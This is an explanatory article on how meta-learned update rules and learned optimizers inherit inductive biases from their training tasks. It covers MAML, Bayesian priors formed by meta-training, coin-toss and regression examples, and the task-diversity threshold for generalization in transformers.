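# Inductive biases inherited by meta-learned update rules and learned optimizers

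## What is a meta-learned update rule, and what is an inductive bias?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which experience with many tasks shapes how a system learns the next one. In ordinary machine learning, a person writes the learning procedure. The system is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The designer chooses the starting weights (usually at random), the step size and the loss function. An update rule is any such procedure that uses new data to change a system's predictions, weights or behaviour. In meta-learning, a second training process, called meta-training, runs over many tasks and sets some or nearly all of the rule's details. The result is a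 meta-learned update rule.

The usual motive for meta-learning is to save data. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by McCoy and colleagues in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. The difference comes from what the network had in place before it saw any of the examples, which is called its inductive bias.

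### Why every learner needs a bias

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the standard definition of inductive bias as anything, other than the data, that influences the conclusion a system reaches. Two simple learners from Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *7.1 Learning Issues* (2023) show why learning requires an inductive bias. Both use labelled examples to learn to sort cases into positive and negative, such as edible and inedible mushrooms. Learner P treats the negative examples in its training data as the only negatives and predicts positive for everything else. Learner N does the reverse. Both classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about every unseen mushroom. Almost anyone would prefer a third learner that picked up on, for instance, the white gills of all the inedible examples. But the training data cannot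 justify that preference, because P and N fit it perfectly too.

The forum post *Inductive Bias* describes inductive bias as a systematic direction in how a learner's beliefs change, and distinguishes it from statistical bias, which is a systematic direction in the learner's errors. A learner without an inductive bias never changes its beliefs, so the word "bias" is not a criticism here.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, since a learner must fix a guess for each of seven possible records (the empty one, two of length one, four of length two). Each learner gets all three mornings right in exactly one history, misses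 one morning in three histories, misses two in another three, and misses all of them in the last. This is because any guess is right under one outcome and wrong under the other, so for each learner the eight histories match one to one with the eight possible strings of hits and misses. Averaged over the histories, every learner is therefore wrong half the time, whether it expects the oatmeal to be the same as yesterday's or the opposite.

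The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are results of this kind. They show that no procedure that goes from data alone to predictions works everywhere, so each one favours some worlds over others. Wolpert drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading, and their objection looks right, because the equivalence requires all eight histories to be equally probable. In such a world yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's, so the premise already assumes that learning is impossible. *7.6 Limitations*, a later section of the same textbook, says that learning is possible because some functions are likelier than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the lack of a universal procedure matters little in practice,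 since the problems people care about share a good deal of structure and the biases of neural networks fit it.

Raymond (2025) points out in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* that the theorems allow a specialised learner to beat the average on tasks that suit it, but give no method for finding the right specialisation. Meta-learning is one such method, which extracts the bias from a sample of tasks. Raymond also separates two forms of bias. A representational bias limits the hypotheses a learner can express, so a learner restricted to straight lines will never produce a curve, whatever the data. A procedural bias determines the order in which the learner searches those hypotheses and which one it chooses. The choice between squared and absolute error is procedural, because squaring gives large errors more weight and so pulls the final answer towards outlying points.

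### The two loops

Meta-training has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary learning, in which the update rule uses data from one task to produce an adapted learner. The outer loop scores that learner, adjusts the update rule to improve the score, and repeats the process with other tasks. A task is a source of data together with a loss, for example photographs of birds to sort by species, with a penalty for each mistake. The outer loop samples tasks from the task distribution, which is the collection of possible tasks and their frequencies.

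Let $\varphi$ stand for everything about the update rule that meta-training may change, and let $U_\varphi(D)$ be the learner that results when the rule has processed the dataset $D$. The objective is then the expected loss after adaptation:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\left[\, L_T^{\text{test}}\big(U_\varphi(D_T^{\text{train}})\big)\right]$$

The objective is the average test loss over tasks $T$ drawn from the task distribution $p(T)$. For each task, we run the rule on the training data and measure the loss of the result on separate test data from the same task. Meta-training searches for the $\varphi$ with the lowest average, in practice over a finite sample of tasks.

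*Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) explains that the test data need to be separate because scoring a learner on the examples it has just learned from gives a distorted estimate of how well it will do on new ones. A rule that only memorised its examples would score very well on them. The paper also contrasts the two-loop arrangement with joint training, which fits one model to all the tasks at once. Suppose half the tasks label cats 1 and dogs 0, and the other half swap the labels. No single classifier does well on both halves, but a rule that can work out from a few labelled photographs which convention applies does well on all the tasks, and the objective above rewards that ability.

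Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to what an individual learns in a lifetime. A newborn gazelle can run within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from its own data. Similarly, tuning the outer loop helps mainly when the inner loop has little data.

### Four places where a learned rule can sit

The symbol $\varphi$ covers very different things in different systems. In the simplest arrangement it is a set of starting weights, and ordinary gradient descent does the rest. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced this method under the name MAML. All tasks share the starting weights $\theta$. For each task $T_i$ in a batch, the inner loop takes a gradient step on a handful of examples:

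$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{T_i}(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L_{T_i}(\theta)$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which in the basic version the designer fixes. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples and moves the starting weights so as to lower the sum over the batch, with a step size $\beta$ of its own:

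$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{T_i}(\theta'_i)$$

This second step has to differentiate through the first, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Because the outer loop evaluates $\theta$ only by how well the weights perform after one step, the starting weights may fit none of the tasks.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, put the step sizes under the outer loop's control as well:

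$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla L_T(\theta)$$

The formula is almost the same, but $\alpha$ now has one entry for every weight, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry near zero almost freezes its weight, and a negative entry moves its weight in the opposite direction from gradient descent. The step sizes can therefore hold a good deal of inductive bias in addition to that in the starting weights. Li and colleagues tested the method on sine curves with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5, frequencies between 0.8 and 1.2, and phases between 0 and π. In each task, the learner saw five, ten or twenty points from one curve and had to fill in the rest, even though countless curves pass through any five points. After 60,000 rounds of meta-training on such tasks, a single step brought a small network closer to the right curve than MAML's step did, whether the learner saw five, ten or twenty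 points.

A learned rule can also update a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it reads its input, instead of its weights. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a biologist who has found a new insect species and measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, reads the three lengths and outputs an expected length for the next specimen, with a margin of uncertainty. During meta-training, the outer loop adjusts the weights over many simulated species. The weights then stay fixed, and all learning about a new species happens in the running summary. Binz and colleagues note that the untrained network is not strictly a learning algorithm, because its predictions do not improve with data. A large language model adapts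 in the same way when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

In the third arrangement, a trained function called a learned optimizer computes the weight updates of another network. It replaces the fixed formula of a hand-written optimizer such as Adam, which combines running averages of past gradients. For example, a learned optimizer meta-trained on many classifiers might read the recent gradients of each weight in a new image classifier and output the change to that weight. Raymond shows that the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, is a natural fit for this role because its memory update includes gradient descent as a special case. The LSTM adds a gated new term to a gated old one. In gradient descent, the old term is the current weights, kept whole, and the new term is the negative gradient, scaled by the step size. Unlike MAML, which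 keeps gradient descent in its inner loop, a free-form network has no guarantee that its updates will converge.

Finally, meta-training can keep the optimizer fixed and learn the objective it optimizes. Raymond meta-learned loss functions for classifiers and found that many of them included a version of label smoothing, although nobody had built it in. Label smoothing is a known technique that discourages overconfident predictions by treating the correct label as slightly less than certain. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a learned network can take a stretch of the agent's actions and rewards as input and output target values, and gradient descent then moves the agent's predictions towards them. Raymond also built a system that combines several of these arrangements, learning starting weights, optimizer and loss together.

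### Prior, support and value learner

Bayesian statistics has the most exact terms for describing what a learner assumes. A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible tasks or hypotheses before it sees data. In the insect example, Binz and colleagues assume that the average lengths of insect species follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The posterior is the updated set of probabilities after the prior is combined with the data using Bayes' rule. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but the posterior for the species' average is centred on about 13.8 cm because the prior shifts the estimate towards 10 cm. With three hundred specimens, the prior would have almost no effect.

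The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by a measure of how well that hypothesis predicted the data, so a hypothesis outside the support stays at zero whatever the data. Suppose the biologist's prior had been spread evenly over averages from 5 to 12 cm, with nothing outside that range. A thousand specimens averaging 14 cm would concentrate the posterior just below 12 cm, and no number of further specimens could move it past that limit. More evidence can overcome a small prior probability but not a zero one. This distinction matters for meta-learning because, for rules that output probabilities, the expected-loss objective makes the task distribution act as the prior.

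Inductive bias matters a good deal for a value learner, a system that infers what people want from their choices, comparisons, demonstrations or words. Such a system needs a prior over the things people might want and a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour relates to what the person wants. Someone who buys the cheaper of two phones may care about money, or may have overlooked the better camera on the other one. The purchase fits both explanations, much as the labelled mushrooms fit both P and N, and the value learner's inductive bias determines which one it acts on.

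### The bias of meta-training itself

Meta-training on sine curves biases the resulting update rule toward sine curves. Meta-training also has its own assumptions, which Chen and colleagues call the meta-inductive bias. They count among these the choice of what the outer loop may adjust (starting weights only, or step sizes as well) and the algorithm that adjusts it. If we treat the tasks as the outer loop's data, the meta-inductive bias is everything else that influences which update rule meta-training produces. That includes the network's architecture, though Bencomo and colleagues found that meta-training can considerably reduce the differences between architectures.

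Some of these choices look technical but help determine what kind of learner comes out. The number of inner steps, for example, is often chosen to limit computation. Raymond notes that scoring the learner after a few inner steps favours rules that improve fast, while scoring it at the end of training favours rules with a good final result. Leaving more to the outer loop is also risky. Chen and colleagues warn that if the meta-inductive bias is broad and the tasks are few, the rule may fit the peculiarities of those tasks and adapt badly to new ones. A third loop on top of the other two would not remove the problem, since it would bring assumptions of its own.

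A person who writes an update rule by hand can read it afterwards, but the assumptions of a meta-learned rule are spread across thousands or millions of weights. These assumptions affect what the rule can learn only slowly or not at all. They come from the training tasks, which somebody may have chosen for convenience, and from settings that somebody chose to save time. If the rule is part of a value learner, the people whose wishes it later has to infer probably had no say in the tasks or the settings.

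## Why does meta-training turn the task distribution into a prior?

During meta-training, an update rule receives data from each task without being told which task produced them. Suppose the tasks are coins, half with a 0.3 probability of heads and half with 0.7, and the rule has to forecast the next toss from the tosses so far. Out of 1,000 simulated episodes, about 500 begin with heads, 350 of them from a 0.7 coin and 150 from a 0.3 coin. The second toss is also heads in about 245 of the 350 and 45 of the 150, or 290 of the 500. The best forecast after one head is therefore a 58% chance of another, and a rule can find that number just by matching frequencies in the simulated data.

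Bayes' rule also gives 0.58. One head raises the probability of the 0.7 coin from 0.5 to 0.7, so the averaged forecast is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule. Among episodes that begin with a given record, tasks occur in proportion to their probability given that record. A rule that fits the samples well therefore forecasts as if it had done the Bayesian calculation.

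### The derivation

Log loss charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 0.5 costs one bit and a forecast of 0.25 costs two. Let $\theta$ be the task, $P(\theta)$ its frequency in the task distribution, $D$ the data so far, $y$ the next outcome and $q(y \mid D)$ the rule's forecast. The expected loss is

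$$L(q)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_D P(D\mid\theta)\sum_y P(y\mid\theta,D)\,\big[-\log q(y\mid D)\big]$$

The forecast $q$ does not depend on $\theta$, because the rule sees only $D$. We can therefore sum over the tasks first. Bayes' rule lets us replace $P(\theta)P(D\mid\theta)$ with $P(D)P(\theta\mid D)$, which gives

$$L(q)=\sum_D P(D)\sum_y P(y\mid D)\,\big[-\log q(y\mid D)\big],\qquad P(y\mid D)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,P(y\mid\theta,D)$$

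The second formula defines the posterior predictive, the forecast that averages over tasks and weights each by its probability given the data. It appears here although nobody told the rule to compute it. For any one dataset $D$, the inner sum then splits in two:

$$\sum_y P(y\mid D)\,\big[-\log q(y\mid D)\big]=H\big(P(\cdot\mid D)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid D)\big)$$

The first term, the entropy, does not depend on $q$, so it remains even with the best forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y P\log(P/q)$, which measures how far the forecast is from the posterior predictive. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. (Since $\log x\le x-1$, its negative is at most $\sum_y (q-P)=0$.) So for every dataset that can occur, only the posterior predictive minimises the loss. Binz and colleagues trace the result to a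 theorem the statistician Aitchison proved in 1975.

Squared error leads to a similar result for rules that output a single number $m(D)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m(D))^2\mid D\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)+\big(m(D)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid D]\big)^2$$

The best output is the posterior mean, the average of $y$ under the posterior predictive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works this out for tasks in which $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. If the weights follow a bell curve across tasks, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is the prediction from ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The strength of the penalty is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. A statistician would normally choose the penalty by hand or trial and error, but a meta-learned rule gets it from the task distribution.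 A rule trained on noisy tasks will therefore shrink its estimates more strongly, even on a new task with little noise.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation describes the best possible forecaster, but meta-training may fall short of it. Binz and colleagues say that the network must be able to express the posterior predictive and that the optimizer must find the weights that do so. They consider the first requirement fairly harmless, since a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theoretical guarantee for the second, only of experiments in which it worked. The output format can also limit the network, since one that can output only bell curves cannot reproduce a forecast with two peaks. Ortega and colleagues add that a recurrent network's memory must have room for everything relevant about the past.

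Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, follows Wakayama and Suzuki in dividing a predictor's squared-error loss into two parts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal Bayesian, and only more data from the task can lower it. The Bayes gap is the actual predictor's extra loss, which better meta-training can lower. Fan counts sensitivity to the order of examples in a prompt as a departure from the ideal. If a task's examples are independent draws, their order carries no information, yet it can affect the predictions of real language models.

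Meta-training also samples a finite number of tasks. If the same few recur throughout, the learner that exactly minimizes the meta-training loss uses a prior over only those tasks, even if they were drawn from a wider collection. Trained transformers sometimes depart from that prior.

The remaining condition is that test tasks come from the same distribution as the meta-training tasks. The expected loss weights each dataset by $P(D)$, so a bad forecast on a rare dataset adds very little to the meta-training loss, and one on a dataset that never occurs adds nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the rule's behaviour on datasets that never occur, which depends on how the network extrapolates. Ortega and colleagues note that this applies to sequences longer than those in meta-training.

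### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

Ortega and colleagues also worked out what information an optimal rule has to store. For a coin of unknown bias, the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the numbers of heads and tails are enough. The optimal predictor therefore has one state for each pair of counts, and heads-tails leads to the same state as tails-heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the predicted probability of heads in each state is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The researchers meta-trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed a lattice much like the theoretical one. This is called amortized inference because the work of inference is done in advance, during meta-training, and the network afterwards needs only one step of computation per toss.

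A picture of one network is weak evidence. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made a more systematic comparison on 14 tasks whose exact Bayesian solution they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-way outcomes, normal distributions and exponential distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. The agent has to balance pulling the lever that has paid better so far against trying the other to learn more about it. The objective in the bandit tasks is expected reward instead of log loss, but it is still averaged over the hidden tasks. The optimum is the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most reward on average if the prior is right.

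To compare behaviour, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their forecasts over 20-step episodes. For bandits, which can have several equally good policies, they compared rewards instead. They meta-trained ten networks per task, and these behaved in a way that was virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The three coin tasks best show where the prior comes from, because they differ only in how the coins' biases are distributed. When all biases are equally likely, the exact forecast for heads starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one head. In a task where most coins favour tails, it starts at 1/6 and rises only to 2/7. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure matched the exact predictor in both cases, so the difference in their forecasts must come from the tasks.

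Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal structure of the meta-trained network and the Bayesian agent using the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, and the transitions and outputs still agree. The researchers trained a small network to translate between the two agents' states and then checked the outputs. Translating network states into Bayesian states preserved the outputs well, but the reverse translation sometimes gave wrong outputs. They suspect that the meta-trained networks store more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but may put the network in two different states, and a fixed translation can't map one state to both.

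So the structural match is looser than the behavioural one. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones, probably because a large random network already gives each input history its own state. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence of learning, and the evidence has to come mainly from the agreement in outputs. The memory condition also matters, since performance fell sharply when networks saw only the last few steps.

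*Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator under the training distribution, on a problem that requires estimating many quantities without knowing the prior they came from. The experiment deliberately uses cases in which the Bayesian estimator performs poorly. The difference between the two was still small compared with the estimator's own shortfall, so the transformer reproduced the weaknesses of its prior too. This is more informative than agreement on easy cases, where any two good methods would give similar results.

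### Choosing the prior on purpose

If the task distribution becomes the prior, anyone who can write a program that samples tasks can give a network the corresponding prior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method called prior-data fitted networks. For most priors, the posterior predictive has no formula, and the usual approximations must be recomputed for each dataset. Prior-data fitted networks instead use a transformer trained on artificial datasets generated from the chosen prior. Some of the labels in each dataset are hidden, and the transformer learns to predict them from the rest. At test time, it takes in a real dataset and outputs its predictions in a single pass.

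They first tried a Gaussian process, a prior over curves for which the exact answer can be computed. The transformer's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and the match improved with more artificial datasets in training. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain too, using a hyperprior, which is a prior over priors. No exact formula exists for this case, but the transformer came closer to the right forecast than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, not counting meta-training. Researchers have since built networks of this kind for RNA folding and genomic prediction, according to the references in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026).

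Someone writes the prior for a prior-data fitted network as a program, so others can read it and object to it. Binz and colleagues point out that meta-learning also works when nobody can write the prior down. For example, a large database of insect measurements would be enough to meta-train a good predictor of insect lengths, without a formula for how lengths vary across species. But the resulting prior depends on what the database contains, including any bias from collectors preferring large and colourful insects.

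Meta-learning may not even require a designed set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner with limited memory can begin to meta-learn on one long stream of data. Because it has finitely many memory states, it must return to some state repeatedly, and each stretch between two returns works like a separate task. They warn that what such a learner picks up is hard to control, and they regard this as an open problem in AI safety.

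MAML, which meta-learns starting weights, can also be read as hierarchical Bayes, a model in which each task's parameters come from a common distribution learned from many tasks. Mikulik and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Grant, Finn and others for this interpretation. The starting weights act as the centre of the prior, and stopping after a few gradient steps keeps the solution near them. In the insect example, the Bayesian estimate of 13.8 cm lies 87% of the way from the prior's centre at 10 cm to the specimens' average of 14.3 cm. A gradient step on the average squared error, starting at 10 cm, gives the same estimate if it covers 87% of that distance.

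But the correspondence is only approximate. With 300 specimens, the Bayesian estimate would cover more than 99% of the distance, while the same single step would still cover 87%. MAML also produces one set of adapted weights, whereas the posterior predictive averages over many possibilities.

### What the two-coin learner does with other coins

Suppose meta-training on the 0.3 and 0.7 coins has succeeded completely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. The learner is then given a new coin that lands heads 19 times in 20 tosses. The lead is 18, so the odds are $(7/3)^{18}$, about four million to one, and the learner forecasts a 0.7 probability of heads on the next toss. A learner with a uniform prior over all biases would forecast 20/22, or about 0.91.

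More heads would not move the two-coin learner's estimate above 0.7, the highest value its prior allows. The data fit both of its hypotheses poorly, since even a 0.7 coin gives 19 or more heads in 20 tosses less than 1% of the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 0.7 coin fits the data far better than the other coin does.

With a fair coin, the learner can become falsely confident. A lead of four heads gives odds of $(7/3)^4$, about 30 to 1, for the 0.7 coin, and a forecast of about 0.69 when the true probability is 0.5. About half of all runs of 20 fair tosses end with a lead of four or more in either direction. The typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so longer runs make the problem worse. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten is unremarkable, and it gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for a false hypothesis. As the lead drifts back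 and forth, the learner can become almost certain of one false hypothesis and later of the other.

This is consistent with the optimality result, whose limits are shown by a bound from Ortega and colleagues. Compared with a forecaster that knew the true task $\theta^*$ from the start, the Bayesian mixture incurs a total extra loss of at most $\log(1/P(\theta^*))$, however long the sequence. The bound is one bit for either of the two training coins. For a task that makes up a millionth of the distribution, it is about 20 bits, which is small over thousands of observations. For a fair coin, $P(\theta^*)$ is zero, so the bound is infinite and the extra loss can grow without limit.

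### Known risk and ignorance of the task

A person who watched the fair coin for long enough might conclude that neither hypothesis was right. The meta-training objective gives a learner no reason to develop that response. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe the problem with a distinction that goes back to the economist Frank Knight. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent values an action $a$ by its expected reward,

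$$Q(a)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_o p_\theta(o\mid a)\,r(o)=\sum_o \bar p(o\mid a)\,r(o)$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $r(o)$ its reward, and $\bar p$ the probability of the outcome after averaging over tasks. Once the agent has taken that average, it makes no difference whether the uncertainty came from a known chance process or from ignorance of the task. A single bet on a coin known to be fair and a single bet on a coin drawn at random from the 0.3 and 0.7 coins both have a 50% chance of winning, and the agent is indifferent between them. It does use its uncertainty about the task when it has several turns and can gain by exploring, but only over the tasks that its prior includes.

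People often don't behave like Bayesians with a single prior. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer to draw from an urn whose mix of colours they know over one whose mix they don't, even when the winning and losing colours are swapped. No single prior can explain this, because anyone who avoids the unknown urn on the grounds that it probably holds too few winning marbles should prefer it after the swap. One model that fits gives the agent several priors and values each action by the prior under which it does worst. As data come in, the priors converge, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian again. Some economists consider this caution irrational, a failure to form a proper prior, while others think it makes little sense to act confidently on a prior one has made up.

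Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed a way to meta-train this sensitivity. They first trained an ensemble of 20 agents with different random starting weights to choose between two urns of white, green and red marbles worth 0, +1 and −1. The agents' value estimates should agree on familiar urns, because all are approaching the same Bayes-optimal solution, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. A second agent, the meta-policy, then learned to choose using the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen, so it learned how choices turn out when the ensemble disagrees.

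The test used yellow marbles, which were new to both. The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles in the urn. If blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, the meta-policy tended to avoid urns with many yellow ones, and if they had carried a reward, it tended to choose them. The same pattern appeared in a simple grid world with grey marbles, where the cautious agent also collected slightly fewer of the marbles it had learned were good. The method therefore adds a response to novelty, but the meta-policy inherits that response from training. It treats all unfamiliar marbles as it learned to treat blue ones, so its response depends on the value the designer chose for blue marbles.

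It would probably not help with the fair coin either. The ensemble detects inputs unlike its training data, and a run of fair tosses resembles that data. A 0.7 coin gives exactly ten heads in 20 tosses about 3% of the time, so every member of an ensemble trained on the two coins would have trained on many such records and learned the same answer to them. The members would agree, so the meta-policy would get no signal that the task was new.

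## Can a learned rule handle tasks it was not trained on?

The two-coin learner does exact Bayesian inference and can consider only its two coins. A trained network only approximates such a learner, and if it is trained on many coins, its departures from exact inference might be useful. For example, it might estimate a new coin's bias from the tosses instead of matching the coin to the nearest one from training. This kind of success on tasks unlike those in meta-training is called meta-generalization.

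A fair coin would be a new task from a familiar family. Like the training coins, it has a fixed chance of heads, and only the value of that chance differs. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails belongs to another family, since no fixed chance of heads describes it. Experiments show that learned rules can perform well on new members of a familiar family if meta-training included enough tasks. They have performed much worse on other families.

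### A limited stock of regression tasks

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a hidden list $w$ of eight weights. Each example has eight random numbers $x$ and a target $y$, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by $w$, plus noise with variance 0.25. A transformer reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target from the examples before it.

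Before meta-training, the researchers drew $M$ lists of weights, one for each training task, sampling each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Every training sequence used one of these lists, with fresh inputs and noise. The tests used new sequences, some from the $M$ training tasks and some from tasks whose weights were newly drawn from the same distribution.

The best possible answer has a formula in both cases. If only the $M$ training tasks can occur, the best estimate of the weights is an average of the training lists:

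$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $S_i$ is the squared error that list $i$ would have made on the examples so far, so the lists that fit best dominate the average. This is the posterior mean under a prior spread evenly over the $M$ tasks. It is a memorizing estimator, because computing it requires a record of all $M$ lists. If the weights can instead be anything the bell curve produces, the best estimate comes from ridge regression:

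$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $y$ is the list of their targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

The two estimators can give very different answers when there is only a single weight. Suppose the training stock contains only the weights 0.5 and 2, the true weight is 1, and ten examples all have $x=1$ and $y=1$. Each example multiplies the odds of 0.5 over 2 by $e^{1.5}$. After ten examples the odds are more than three million to one, and the memorizing estimator returns 0.5. Ridge regression returns 10/10.25, or about 0.98.

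The main transformer had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about $2^6$ (64) training tasks, its errors closely matched those of the memorizing estimator, so it was almost optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it did better than the memorizing estimator on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. With $2^{15}$ (32,768), it matched ridge regression on new tasks, even though each training task appeared about 3,900 times during training and memorizing them all would have given a lower training loss.

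The change became clearer when Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding tasks. With up to $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data pushed the transformer towards memorizing, as one would expect from the repetition. With $2^{15}$ tasks or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. The effect reverses at what the researchers call the task diversity threshold.

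The two estimators converge as $M$ grows, but this does not explain the result, because at the threshold the memorizing estimator was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Blurred memorization does not explain it either. The researchers replaced each training list in the memorizing estimator with a cloud of similar lists and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat this version.

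The threshold roughly doubled each time the list of weights doubled in length, from about $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 weights to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32. The space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so a rule that needed a training task close to every test task would have required far more training tasks.

### Training time, weight decay and model size

To check that the transformers had not stopped training too early, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller four-layer model for two million steps, four times as long as usual. Its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. When trained on few tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and later turned towards the memorizing estimator. The turn came later with more tasks, at a step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of training tasks. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the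 model did not turn within the two million steps, although a turn would have been expected from the trend at smaller $M$.

Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, lowered the threshold for generalization but made the predictions worse. Adding layers to the small model or widening it raised the threshold, while widening the main model made no difference.

A larger network can need more training tasks before it generalizes, because it can use the extra capacity to memorize a fixed set of tasks. The effect of task diversity also depends on the learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which uses fixed features of the input, with one that learns its features. More diverse training tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for both, but the kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks,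 while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

### A prior over solutions

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best estimator for the training distribution. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, under a prior that covers every weight list. The transformer acts as if it had that wider prior, although its training data contained only $M$ tasks.

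Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this with a second prior, which covers solutions instead of tasks. They treat meta-training as a comparison between a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. The odds between them depend on how well each fits the training data and how complex it is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

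$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. They fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's outputs.

Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term determines which solution is favored. Ridge regression, the generalizing solution, takes the same few lines of code regardless of the number of tasks, while the memorizing estimator for 32,768 lists of eight weights has to store 262,144 numbers. The model therefore learns the generalizing solution first. As training continues, the evidence term grows, and the memorizing solution can replace it because it fits the training tasks better.

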